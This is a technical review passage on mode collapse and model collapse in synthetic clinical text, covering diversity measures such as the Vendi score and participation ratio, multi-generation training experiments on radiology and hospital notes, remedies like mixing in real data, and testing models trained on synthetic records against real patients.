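The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other. The generator makes samples, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real data. If the discriminator classifies one kind of sample as real, training rewards the generator for making little else. In text generation, according to *InitialGAN* (2022), the discriminator then learns to recognize the repeated samples, and the generator switches to another kind and never learns more than a small part of the real distribution.

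Researchers also use "mode collapse" for a similar result in today's language models, which have no discriminator. *PRISM* (2026) applies the term to models whose outputs concentrate on a few familiar meanings after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Unlike model collapse, it needs no chain of models trained on one another's output and can affect the first dataset a generator produces.

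### Causes

The cause of mode collapse is easy to find in a rule-based generator, because someone wrote the templates. Pittman's program varies the words but always produces the same five-sentence story in the same order.

Language models can generate a narrow range of patients even though their training text describes many kinds. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. Five other model families also had one number that came up far more often than the rest. A developer who asks such a model a thousand times for "a patient with moderate depression" should expect to get the same patient very often.

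Post-training makes this worse. Jang and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from the requested proportions, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers release every training stage, the distance was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In preference training, the model learns to produce answers like those that people or models chose as the better of two. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the collapse to these choices, because annotators systematically favor familiar text.

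Preference training cannot be the whole cause, because the distance had already grown in the stage before it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of another open model, Olmo 3, through the same sequence of stages with different training data. The version that learned from the answers of only two other models lost 62% of its diversity of meaning in the first stage. The version with more varied sources had lost 38% by the same point, and a further 23% in preference training. The comparison is imperfect because the second version started from the first one's weights, but it suggests a risk in fine-tuning a patient generator on text from a single larger model.

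Repeating one prompt and sampling at a low temperature worsen mode collapse. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated heart-disease consultations at a temperature of only 0.2. Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. In some of Jang's tests, the model favored its top answer so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

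### Many words, one story

Karouzos's team had each model write 16 stories per prompt. The final reasoning version's stories varied more in wording than the base version's (a score of 0.80, up from 0.23) but less in meaning (0.20, down from 0.54). An automated judge comparing the stories in pairs preferred the final version's more than 97% of the time, so a reviewer who rated stories one by one would probably also have favored the collapsed set.

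Synthetic patient complaints can differ in wording but repeat the same content. For example, the invented complaints "I wake at four and lie there worrying about work" and "Since spring my nights end early because my job preys on my mind" share no words, but both describe early waking caused by worry about a job. A thousand more such sentences would add little to what a model could learn about depression.

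### Measures between documents

The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share. The Jaccard index is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either, and word-overlap diversity is 1 minus the average index over all pairs. The two complaints above score 1, the maximum, although they describe the same symptom. "I have pain in my chest" and "I have no pain in my chest" share six of seven words and score only 0.14, but a clinician would treat them very differently. Longer texts also score lower because they share more frequent words, such as "the" and "and".

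**Embedding diversity** comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is close to 1 for near-copies. Embedding diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts.

A similarity score means little without a human comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. It treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20%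 to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. In new answers from 15 models, including some released in 2026, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable set of human answers, so nobody knows whether models use the metaphor more often than people do.

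Clinical tasks have the same problem. Almost everyone who describes the Cat Rescue drawing mentions a cat and a tree, so real transcripts will also be similar to one another.

The average also doesn't show how the texts are distributed. A corpus with one dominant story and a few rare alternatives can have the same average similarity as a thousand loose variations on a theme. The number of texts does not systematically change the average, but their length can. In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (Stolte and Fetzer, 2026), the average distance from the center of the corpus nearly tripled, from 0.053 to 0.151, when the dialogues were shortened from about 71 sentences to 8.

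**The participation ratio** counts the directions in which a corpus varies. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings differ most, then the next, and so on. It gives the variance along each one, called an eigenvalue (λ). The ratio is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

| Variance along five directions | Calculation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20² / 80 | 5.0 |
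| 10, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 20² / 136 | 2.9 |
| 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20² / 260 | 1.5 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2² / 0.8 | 5.0 |

The last row has a tenth of the variance of the first but the same score, because the participation ratio ignores how far apart the texts are. A corpus of near-copies that differ in many trivial ways can therefore look varied. For example, Schaeffer's time metaphors were the least varied of twelve topics by average similarity within each model, but among the most varied by participation ratio. The river metaphors differed only slightly from one another, but in many directions.

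The score depends heavily on sample size, because *n* texts can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions. Stolte and Fetzer's main dataset scored 41.5 with all 401 dialogues and an average of 23.3 with random samples of 51.

**The Vendi score**, which *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced, is an effective number of different items. A program fills an *n* × *n* table with the similarity of every pair of texts, divides it by *n* and finds the eigenvalues, which now add up to 1. The score is

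VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to *n*, the number of texts, when no two have anything in common. Four texts score 2 if they form two unrelated pairs of identical texts.

Real texts on one subject are always somewhat similar, which lowers the score. If 16 texts express 16 different ideas and every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is only 3.9. In Karouzos et al., the score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 over 16 outputs, averaged across 15 tasks. The fall is meaningful, but a score of 3.4 does not mean the base model produced only three or four ideas.

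The Vendi score also gives rare cases very little weight. A corpus of 99 identical mild cases and one completely different severe case scores 1.06. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the formula with a setting called the order. The same corpus scores 1.7 at order 0.1, which gives more weight to rare items, and 1.01 at infinite order, which is the most sensitive to duplicates. Because the maximum score equals the number of texts, reviewers should compare scores only between corpora of equal size.

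**Coverage**, the share of the real data that has a counterpart in the synthetic data, partly measures whether the variety matches that of real patients, which none of the measures above do. A program can calculate it from embeddings by measuring the distance from each real transcript to its fifth-nearest real neighbor and checking whether any synthetic transcript lies within that distance. Reviewers can also compare clinical categories. *SynGP500* (2025), a set of 500 synthetic Australian general practice notes, compares its mix of presenting complaints with a survey of real consultations. Most categories are within one or two percentage points, but the "other" category is 12.3 points too small. The developers wanted more of the conditions on the training curriculum, which is reasonable for teaching but leaves less room for unusual complaints.

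*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared the types of medical concept in real notes and in rewritten ones. The types that rewriting most often dropped included mental processes, medical devices and spaces in the body.

Coverage never falls as a developer adds synthetic texts, so a very large corpus may cover nearly all of the real sample by chance even if 95% of its texts repeat one story. Coverage also cannot detect that the corpus lacks a type of patient if the real sample lacks it too.

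### Synthetic notes on low self-esteem

*Leveraging reddit data for context-enhanced synthetic health data generation* (Garg, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite 2,173 posts from two Reddit forums, one on depression and one on suicide, as clinical notes. The prompt included any phrases that annotators had marked as expressing low self-esteem. The team then compared the synthetic notes with the original posts, with MediNote (a collection derived from published case reports) and with notes from the Mayo Clinic.

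| | Reddit posts | Synthetic notes | MediNote | Mayo notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 2,173 | 2,173 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| Different words in the whole corpus | 8,842 | 8,590 | 25,849 | 6,897 |
| TTR of the whole corpus | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Word-overlap diversity | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The synthetic notes contain more different words than the Mayo notes and have much less variety of meaning.

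The Mayo notes are a poor match for the synthetic notes, though. They come from a study of cognitive aging and probably cover many subjects, while every synthetic note began as a post on one of two closely related forums. The synthetic notes' type-token ratio is also lowered by the length of the corpus. Dividing the number of distinct words by the ratio implies about 310,000 words of synthetic text and 90,000 of Mayo text. With the length correction used earlier for transcripts, this difference in length accounts for about half of the gap between the ratios.

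The Reddit column is more informative because the synthetic notes retell the same 2,173 posts. Subject and number of texts are therefore equal, yet embedding diversity fell from 0.71 to 0.46. Some of the drop comes from the notes' shared four-part format and formal tone, which real notes would also have, and some comes from notes that fail to retell the post. Garg and colleagues examined 49 weak cases by hand, and in more than half the model had instead written stock statements about mental health support services.

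A classifier for low self-esteem did better on the synthetic notes (F1 0.86) than on the posts (F1 0.60). The higher score may be a symptom of mode collapse, since uniform notes are easier to classify. The prompts had also supplied the phrases the classifier had to find. The team had no labeled real notes to test it on.

The SynGP500 paper cites an average similarity of 0.52 as evidence against mode collapse. That is an embedding diversity of 0.48, almost the same as in Garg's synthetic notes. The two sets cover different subjects and may have been measured with different embedding models, so the comparison is weak evidence of mode collapse in SynGP500, but the 0.52 figure alone is no stronger as evidence against it.

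### German dialogues with planned variation

To train a model that fills in a medical history form, Stolte and Fetzer generated German conversations between clinicians and patients about sexually transmitted infections. One language model wrote the completed form, and another then wrote a conversation to fit it. In the full version, the program also drew random settings for each conversation, including one of seven conversation types, seven styles, nine patient profiles and three levels of health literacy, and personas for the clinician and patient. A planner chose which of 15 topics to discuss and in what order.

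They compared 401 of these dialogues with 51 that they had made before adding the settings and the planner. In samples of 51, the participation ratio was 23.3 with planned variation and 9.2 without it. Over 200 random samples from the larger set, the ratio ranged mostly from 20.3 to 26.3, so random sampling does not explain the difference. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 51 dialogues of each kind and had it fill in forms for 28 test conversations. It filled in 64.8% of the fields correctly after training on the varied dialogues, 57.5% after training on the others, and 52.5% without this training.

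The experiment does not isolate variety as the cause. The older dialogues used an earlier version of the form, so a model trained on them may have learned habits that lowered its score on the new one. They were also longer (846 words against 652), although the effect of length on the participation ratio seems too small to matter. Volunteers acted out the 28 test conversations, but the scripts came from the full version of the generator, which favors the model trained on that version's output. Each model was trained only once, and the older dataset is a single batch, so the experiment cannot show how much another batch would differ.

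The average distance between two conversations was slightly larger in the older set (0.089 against 0.076), even though its conversations differed in fewer ways. Adding those 51 dialogues to the other 401 lowered the participation ratio from 41.5 to 31.1, because the gap between the two groups became the main direction of variation. A developer who adds a distinct group of severe patients could see the same drop and wrongly conclude that the corpus had become less varied.

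Comparison with human dialogue is partly reassuring. Short online exchanges between real doctors and patients scored 24.3, and mock consultations between clinicians and role-players scored 18.3, all in samples of 51. But when Stolte and Fetzer compared larger samples, their method of handling length determined whether the synthetic or the human dialogues scored higher.

### Repairs

The German study's most useful idea is to let an ordinary program make the random choices and use the language model only for the writing. Jang's results explain why, since a model that favors 42 when picking a number will not pick patients evenly either. Using personas alone is a weaker fix. When Jang and colleagues ran each pairing of a persona and an opinion question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairs. Each persona adds about one answer, so variety depends on the number of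 personas and how much they differ in ways that matter to the question.

Using several prompts can also make the wording more varied. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients asking how to prepare for a colonoscopy. At each turn, the program chose at random among prompts about food, other themes or the previous answer, had the model write ten questions, and picked one. For GPT-4.1, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct rose from 0.24 with a single simple prompt to 0.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 0.40 with the single prompt, so changing the model increased variety about as much as changing the method. The study measured only wording here and had no real patients' questions for comparison. It also warns that prompts asking for creativity may have produced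 too many unusual questions.

Asking a model for a distribution of answers uses knowledge that repeated sampling leaves unused. When Jang's team asked GPT-4o once for the percentage of Americans who would choose each answer to a survey question, its estimates were at a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when the team added up the answers of 100 personas. A developer could ask for twenty ways moderate depression presents, with the share of patients for each, and have a program draw from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that plainly asking for all the answers at once worked about as well as the more complex prompt in *Verbalized Sampling*. A distance of 0.22 is still large, so published clinical rates are a better source for the shares wherever they exist.

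If a developer has enough text from real patients, fine-tuning on it can directly correct how varied a model's output is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can be less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring it closer to the target in either case.

### Whether the added variety is clinically real

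Schaeffer's team tried five reworded prompts. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, which raised the participation ratio across all the models' answers from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be due to chance, so most of the gain in participation ratio may have been in style.

Incoherence also raises diversity scores. When Li's team tested its generator without personas or a clinical plan, that version had the highest word entropy of all the versions but the lowest scores from human raters, including 6.2 out of 10 for keeping to the roles of doctor and patient, against 9.2 for the full system. The full system generated 9,714 dialogues from 256 real consultations by changing ages slightly and redrawing other attributes, including symptoms, at random. Its dialogues varied less in length than real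 consultations, with a standard deviation of 4.5 turns against 12.3. Random redrawing can also pair symptoms and manners that seldom occur together in patients.

The most direct check is to have clinicians label each patient's presentation and compare the share of patients with each one. The figures below are invented and describe patients at one severity level of depression.

| Main complaint | Real patients | One repeated prompt | Equal draws from a list |
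|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | 25% | 80% | 14.3% |
| Low mood | 20% | 15% | 14.3% |
| Tiredness | 15% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Worthlessness | 15% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Poor concentration | 10% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Appetite | 10% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Restlessness | 5% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Effective number of complaints | 6.3 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Distance from real patients | 0 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The effective number of complaints is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of their shares, the same formula the Vendi Score applies to eigenvalues. Drawing every complaint with equal probability produces more variety than real patients show, and nearly three times as much restlessness. Drawing complaints at their real rates would fix both problems, and the reviewer would then check which complaints occur together.

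Labeling takes time, so the embedding measures are still worth running first on the whole corpus. Suppose a reviewer has 50 real transcripts of severe aphasia and 2,000 synthetic ones. The reviewer cuts them all to a similar length, draws 200 samples of 50 synthetic transcripts, and checks where the value for the real transcripts falls among the sample values. If the synthetic samples are almost always less varied than the real transcripts, clinicians should label the synthetic transcripts before anyone trains on them.

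The reviewer should repeat this at each severity level. Four prompts, one per level, tend to produce four clusters. The gaps between clusters raise the average distance in the pooled corpus, so it can be high even if each cluster contains the same patient 500 times.

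## Training on generated records over several generations

A generator's narrow range becomes a bigger problem when someone trains the next generator on its output, because the new model learns the old one's omissions and adds its own. Over several rounds, this can cause model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) report in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare cases disappear early and that, after many rounds, the output barely resembles the original data.

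### How generated notes become training data

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose early pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) shows only faintly on a chest X-ray. AI software drafts a report of "no acute findings", and the hospital files it. A later model trained on the archive learns that such an X-ray is normal. The paper cites survey figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals already use generative AI in clinical workflows.

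Smaller losses also accumulate over generations. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, which covers AI-assisted inpatient notes, warns that details such as timing, acuity and uncertainty can drop out of generated text, so "possible early pneumonia" might become "pneumonia". *The new narrative medicine* points out that the maker of DAX Copilot, a note-drafting tool, advertises training on more than 10 million patient encounters. As AI writes more notes, such datasets will contain more AI-generated text.

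Privacy rules can also lead developers to train generators on synthetic records. A hospital that cannot share its real notes may release synthetic ones, and an outside developer who trains a generator on them never has access to the originals.

### How a 1% finding disappears

Suppose that 1 in 100 real X-ray reports mentions a lung nodule, a small spot that is sometimes an early cancer. A generator learns this rate perfectly and writes 100 reports. The next generator trains only on those 100, learns their rate perfectly, and writes 100 more. The chance that none of the first 100 reports mentions a nodule is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next generator learns a rate of zero, and no later batch can mention one.

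| Passes | Chance that nodules have vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 73% |

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this kind of resampling for words in a language model. The average rate over many chains stays at 1% because the chains that keep the finding come to overstate it, offsetting those that lose it. After four passes, the 31% of chains that still mention nodules do so in about 3% of their reports. If the process continues, every chain eventually mentions nodules in either all or none of its reports, with a 1% chance of ending at all.

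Seddik's team also derives how fast overall diversity falls. If D is the chance that two randomly chosen records differ, then on average

Dₘ = (1 − 1/n)ᵐ × D₀

after *m* passes of *n* records each. With 100 records and four passes, D is still 96% of its starting value. A reviewer who tracks only average diversity would therefore see almost no change while many rare findings disappear.

Larger batches slow the loss of rare findings. With 1,000 reports per pass, the chance that nodules vanish within four passes is only about 2%. This assumes that generators reproduce rates faithfully, but developers usually set them to favor likely words. If a model makes a single choice between mentioning a nodule (1%) and not mentioning one (99%), sampling at a temperature of 0.7 cuts the 1% to 0.14% on the first pass and to less than 0.01% on the second. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025)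 treats the model's parameters as taking a random walk from one generation to the next, and likewise concludes that biased estimates speed up collapse.

### Four generations of clinical notes

He et al. fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports and used it to generate the same number of synthetic reports. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only the synthetic reports, and repeated this up to generation 4. Each generation started from the same original model, so any decline had to come from the training data. They ran the same experiment on 790 hospital notes from several specialties and, with the larger model Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records from an eye clinic.

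The vocabulary of the X-ray reports fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. The impression, the section that gives the radiologist's conclusion, originally had a mean length of 39 words with a standard deviation of 33.6. By generation 4, the standard deviation was 7.2. None of the sampled reports still mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture. Most of the remaining findings were the most common diagnoses: pneumonia, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart.

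Chance alone cannot explain this loss, because a finding present in 1% of 216,307 reports appears more than 2,000 times, far too often to vanish by chance in four passes. The sampling settings are a more likely cause. He et al. used a temperature of 0.7 and let the model choose only among the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability. In the single-choice example above, the 95% cutoff would remove the nodule on the first pass, since "no nodule" already has 99%. Real reports spread the decision over many words, so findings are lost more slowly.

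The hospital notes declined more gradually. In the table below, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Notes | Different words | Type-token ratio | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 18,970 | 0.042 | 656 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 18,258 | 0.070 | 464 | 81 |
| Generation 2 | 10,988 | 0.040 | 379 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 7,494 | 0.026 | 303 | 440 |
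| Generation 4 | 5,850 | 0.020 | 222 | 787 |

After the first generation, the vocabulary was almost intact and the type-token ratio had risen, but 29% of the medical terms had disappeared. The ratio rose because the text shrank from about 447,000 words to 260,000, according to the table. A reviewer who checked only vocabulary would have missed the loss of medical terms.

### Reports that ignored the X-ray

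A model that writes about a particular patient has more information than one that invents reports from nothing. He et al. used R2GenGPT, which writes reports from X-rays, to test whether this helps. Every generation received the same 9,781 real X-rays, and only the training reports were synthetic.

The reports still converged. By generation 4 the model used 94 different words, down from 8,186, and only 0.9% of its reports were unique, which is about 90 different texts for 9,781 X-rays. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a serious condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The 40.3% is probably a share of all reports rather than only those for patients with a critical finding, because by then the model called 95% of X-rays normal and detected only 8% of critical findings.

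The decline is clear, but some details conflict. Detection of pneumothorax falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis and rises from 34% to 95% in another. The rise may come from counting phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as detections, since the same share of reports called the X-ray normal. The team also generated these reports with beam search, which keeps only the few most probable wordings at each step. This favors stock text even in a single generation, so a model that samples more freely might have declined more slowly.

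A similar loss occurred when a medium-sized GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions from each patient's diagnoses and medications. Practical instructions, such as when to take a medicine or return for follow-up, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words.

### The eye clinic, where vocabulary grew

In the eye-clinic records, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456 over the same four generations, and the type-token ratio also rose. The number of terms per 1,000 words that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%, and the number of drug and procedure names per 1,000 words fell by 69.1%. He and colleagues attribute the growth in vocabulary to irrelevant, non-clinical words.

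*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists the usual warning signs of collapse, including falling entropy and fewer distinct phrases. A monitor based on those signs could have rated the eye-clinic records as improving.

A repetition penalty, which makes words the model has already used less likely, may explain the difference from the X-ray reports. The team applied one to Qwen3-8B but lists none for the GPT-2 reports. When Shumailov and colleagues tried a stronger penalty, later generations did worse, with about double the perplexity. But the Qwen3-8B and GPT-2 runs also differed in specialty and number of records, so the penalty is only a plausible cause. The 78.5% is also a rate per 1,000 words, and padding a record with irrelevant words lowers that rate even if every diagnosis is still there. Counting the records that name the patient's type of glaucoma would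 show whether the diagnoses were lost or diluted.

### What physicians had to rewrite

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. There were four summaries for each of 25 patients, one from each generation, and the physicians did not know which generation a summary came from. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 65.4% after one round of training on synthetic ones. In the last two generations they changed 87.6% on average and kept less than 22% of what the model had written. They agreed fairly well with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.71 and 0.75).

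He and colleagues conclude that the summaries became clinically useless after two rounds. That is true of these models, but their summaries were poor from the start. Few hospitals would use software whose summaries need more than half their text changed. The experiment does not show how quickly a better system would decline.

### Three remedies

He et al. tested remedies on GPT-2 with 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. They mixed in fresh real reports at each generation, increased the number of synthetic reports to 25,000 by the last generation, or filtered the mixture for quality.

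| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Real reports only (generation 0) | about 5.4 |
| 5,000 synthetic | 211.5 |
| 10,000 rising to 25,000 synthetic | 346.6 |
| 5,000, of which 25% real | 8.2 |
| 5,000, of which 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 5,000, of which 50% real | 6.8 |
| 5,000, of which 75% real | 6.2 |

Adding more synthetic reports did not help. He et al. say it worsened the decline, but the 211.5 figure has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference between the two synthetic-only rows could easily be noise.

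Most of the benefit of real data came with the first 25%, but the team recommends at least 50–75%, and the vocabulary figures support caution. With 25% real data and no filtering, the model's output had only 43 different words, compared with 62 for purely synthetic training. The model could again predict real reports, but the reports it wrote still varied very little. Developers who want a model to generate notes, and not just process real ones, should therefore measure its output separately.

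The filter used a separate language model to place every report in an embedding space. It kept the three quarters of synthetic reports closest to real ones and favored the most unusual real reports. With 25% real data, this raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 and the density of medical terms from 49% to 65% of the original level. Favoring unusual real reports matters because a filter that only kept synthetic text resembling typical real text would itself remove rare cases. He et al. did not report whether masses, nodules or fractures reappeared under any of the remedies.

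Results for synthetic X-ray images were less consistent. Training on synthetic images alone raised the share of men from 53% to 70%. With 50% real images, the share stayed at 53%, but including 25% real images did not reduce the narrowing of ages around middle age.

### Whether keeping the real data prevents collapse

Shumailov's team fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the previous one. Perplexity on real text started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly. They also proved that a chain with no real data must eventually collapse, even if each model learns its training data perfectly.

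Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such experiments discard the old data at each step. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous set, error on held-out stories rose. When they added the new stories to all the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. Models trained on a larger set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

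They explain the result with a simple linear model in which each generation adds some error. If new data replaces old, these errors add up in full, as 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If the data accumulates, generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, and its error is weighted by 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic sets gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

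| Generations | Replace | Replace with larger synthetic sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Later theory mostly supports this, with conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under standard statistical assumptions. Without them, collapse can be arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on a large accumulated pool still does worse than one trained on the real data alone. The table above also shows error with accumulated data levelling off at more than 1.5 times its starting value.

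Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers. Some concern average error on real data, and others concern the loss of rare cases. They considered how realistic each study was and expect no catastrophic rise in average error for large models trained on web data. They do expect rare real data to be lost, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

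Clinical developers most need to keep rare cases, and average error barely reflects them. In Gerstgrasser's own experiment with face photographs, for example, the faces generated with accumulated data still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

Even a count of rare cases can mislead, because it doesn't show whether the typical examples are disappearing. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of fresh real pictures and deliberately distorted synthetic ones. After the last round, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Generated X-ray reports could likewise keep the word "fracture" while losing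 descriptions of a typical fracture.

### Which conditions match hospital practice

Hospitals keep old notes, so their archives resemble the accumulating pool in Gerstgrasser et al. more than the setup in He et al., where each generation of data replaces the last. He et al. acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice. Each new note concerns a new patient, and clinicians correct some of the drafts. But the X-ray experiment suggests that new patients alone may not be enough protection, because the model had a real image every time and still produced stock reports.

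However, archived notes protect a model only if developers continue to train on them, and a developer who wants current drugs, codes and templates may use only the last few years of notes. Seddik's team simulated this by training each model on a fixed number of recent generations, which delayed collapse but did not prevent it. When they instead sampled at random from all generations and the original real data, the drift soon leveled off, and only one of 100 runs had collapsed after 500 generations.

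*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable. A classifier trained once on notes from a fixed generator, itself trained on real records, inherits that generator's faults, but they do not grow. Two generators that each retrain only on the other's output have no stable source.

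The harshest condition in He's study applies when a hospital releases only synthetic notes, and others train new generators on them and share the output. Nobody who receives the synthetic notes can mix the real ones back in, so the hospital has to check each new generation against its originals.

Remedies that depend on the share of real data require knowing which notes people wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse offer no way to identify these notes in an unlabeled collection. He et al. therefore want hospitals to tag generated text permanently in the record, and *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical paper, also attributes the loop to missing information about where text came from. Without tags, the safest source of real text is notes written before a hospital adopted AI drafting. Their drugs and codes may be out of date, but they still mention the masses,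 nodules and fractures that later generations of synthetic records lose.

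## Testing a model trained on synthetic data against real patients

The checks described so far compare synthetic records with real ones, but they do not establish how well a model trained on those records will work in a clinic. A dataset can fail a check without harming the model, or pass every check and still misrepresent illness. The direct test is to train the model on the synthetic records and score it on real patients whose records were not used to generate them. In the survey by Apartsin and Aperstein, most studies of synthetic clinical messages and conversations skipped this test and scored their models only on synthetic text held back from training.

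### Four designs

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025), in *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, compared the main designs on one task, recognizing posts by people with suicidal thoughts. The real posts came from Reddit. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the synthetic ones, which covered risk factors that were rare or missing in the real posts, such as dementia and stigma against sexual minorities. The team trained ALBERT, a small language model, on real posts, synthetic posts and a mixture, and tested each version on both real and synthetic posts.

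| Trained on | Accuracy on real posts | Accuracy on synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic posts | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A model trained and tested on synthetic posts reached an accuracy of 0.87. This shows that the software runs and that the model can learn whatever separates the generator's suicidal posts from its other posts, but it is not evidence of how the model would perform on real people. A low score would mean that the labels and the text do not match even within the dataset.

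A model trained on synthetic posts and tested on real ones had an accuracy of 0.72. This design, usually called "train on synthetic, test on real", measures what a clinic would care about, but the score is hard to interpret alone because recognizing suicidal thoughts in short posts might be difficult for any model. The version trained on real posts scored 0.87 on the same test posts, so the task was feasible and training on synthetic data lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points.

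The model trained on the mixture scored 0.88 on real posts, one point higher than the model trained on real posts alone, a gain that could easily be chance. The mixed set had 147 more posts than the synthetic set, so it probably contained about 147 real posts, although the paper's description is ambiguous. If so, adding those few real posts to the synthetic ones raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.88. The study did not train a model on the same 147 real posts alone, which is the fair baseline for any such mixture, so there is no way to tell whether the synthetic posts contributed to the score.

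These comparisons also depend on keeping the test patients' records out of the generator's training data. Otherwise, the synthetic data can pass details of those patients to the model being tested and make the test too easy. Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, avoided this by training their generators on 10,000 real records and testing the final models on a different 10,000.

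### Why synthetic test scores mislead

Label leakage occurs when a text reveals its label in a way that real patients' text does not. Suppose a developer prompts a language model to write as a patient with a PHQ-9 total of 22. The model uses the questionnaire's wording and writes, "Nearly every day I feel like a failure, I can't eat, and I barely sleep." A second model, trained to predict scores from such texts, learns that "nearly every day" goes with a high total. It will do very well on new texts from the same generator, because they contain the same wording. A real patient with a total of 22 got that score by ticking boxes on a form. When asked how she is, she may talk about a problem with her landlord and use none of the form's wording.

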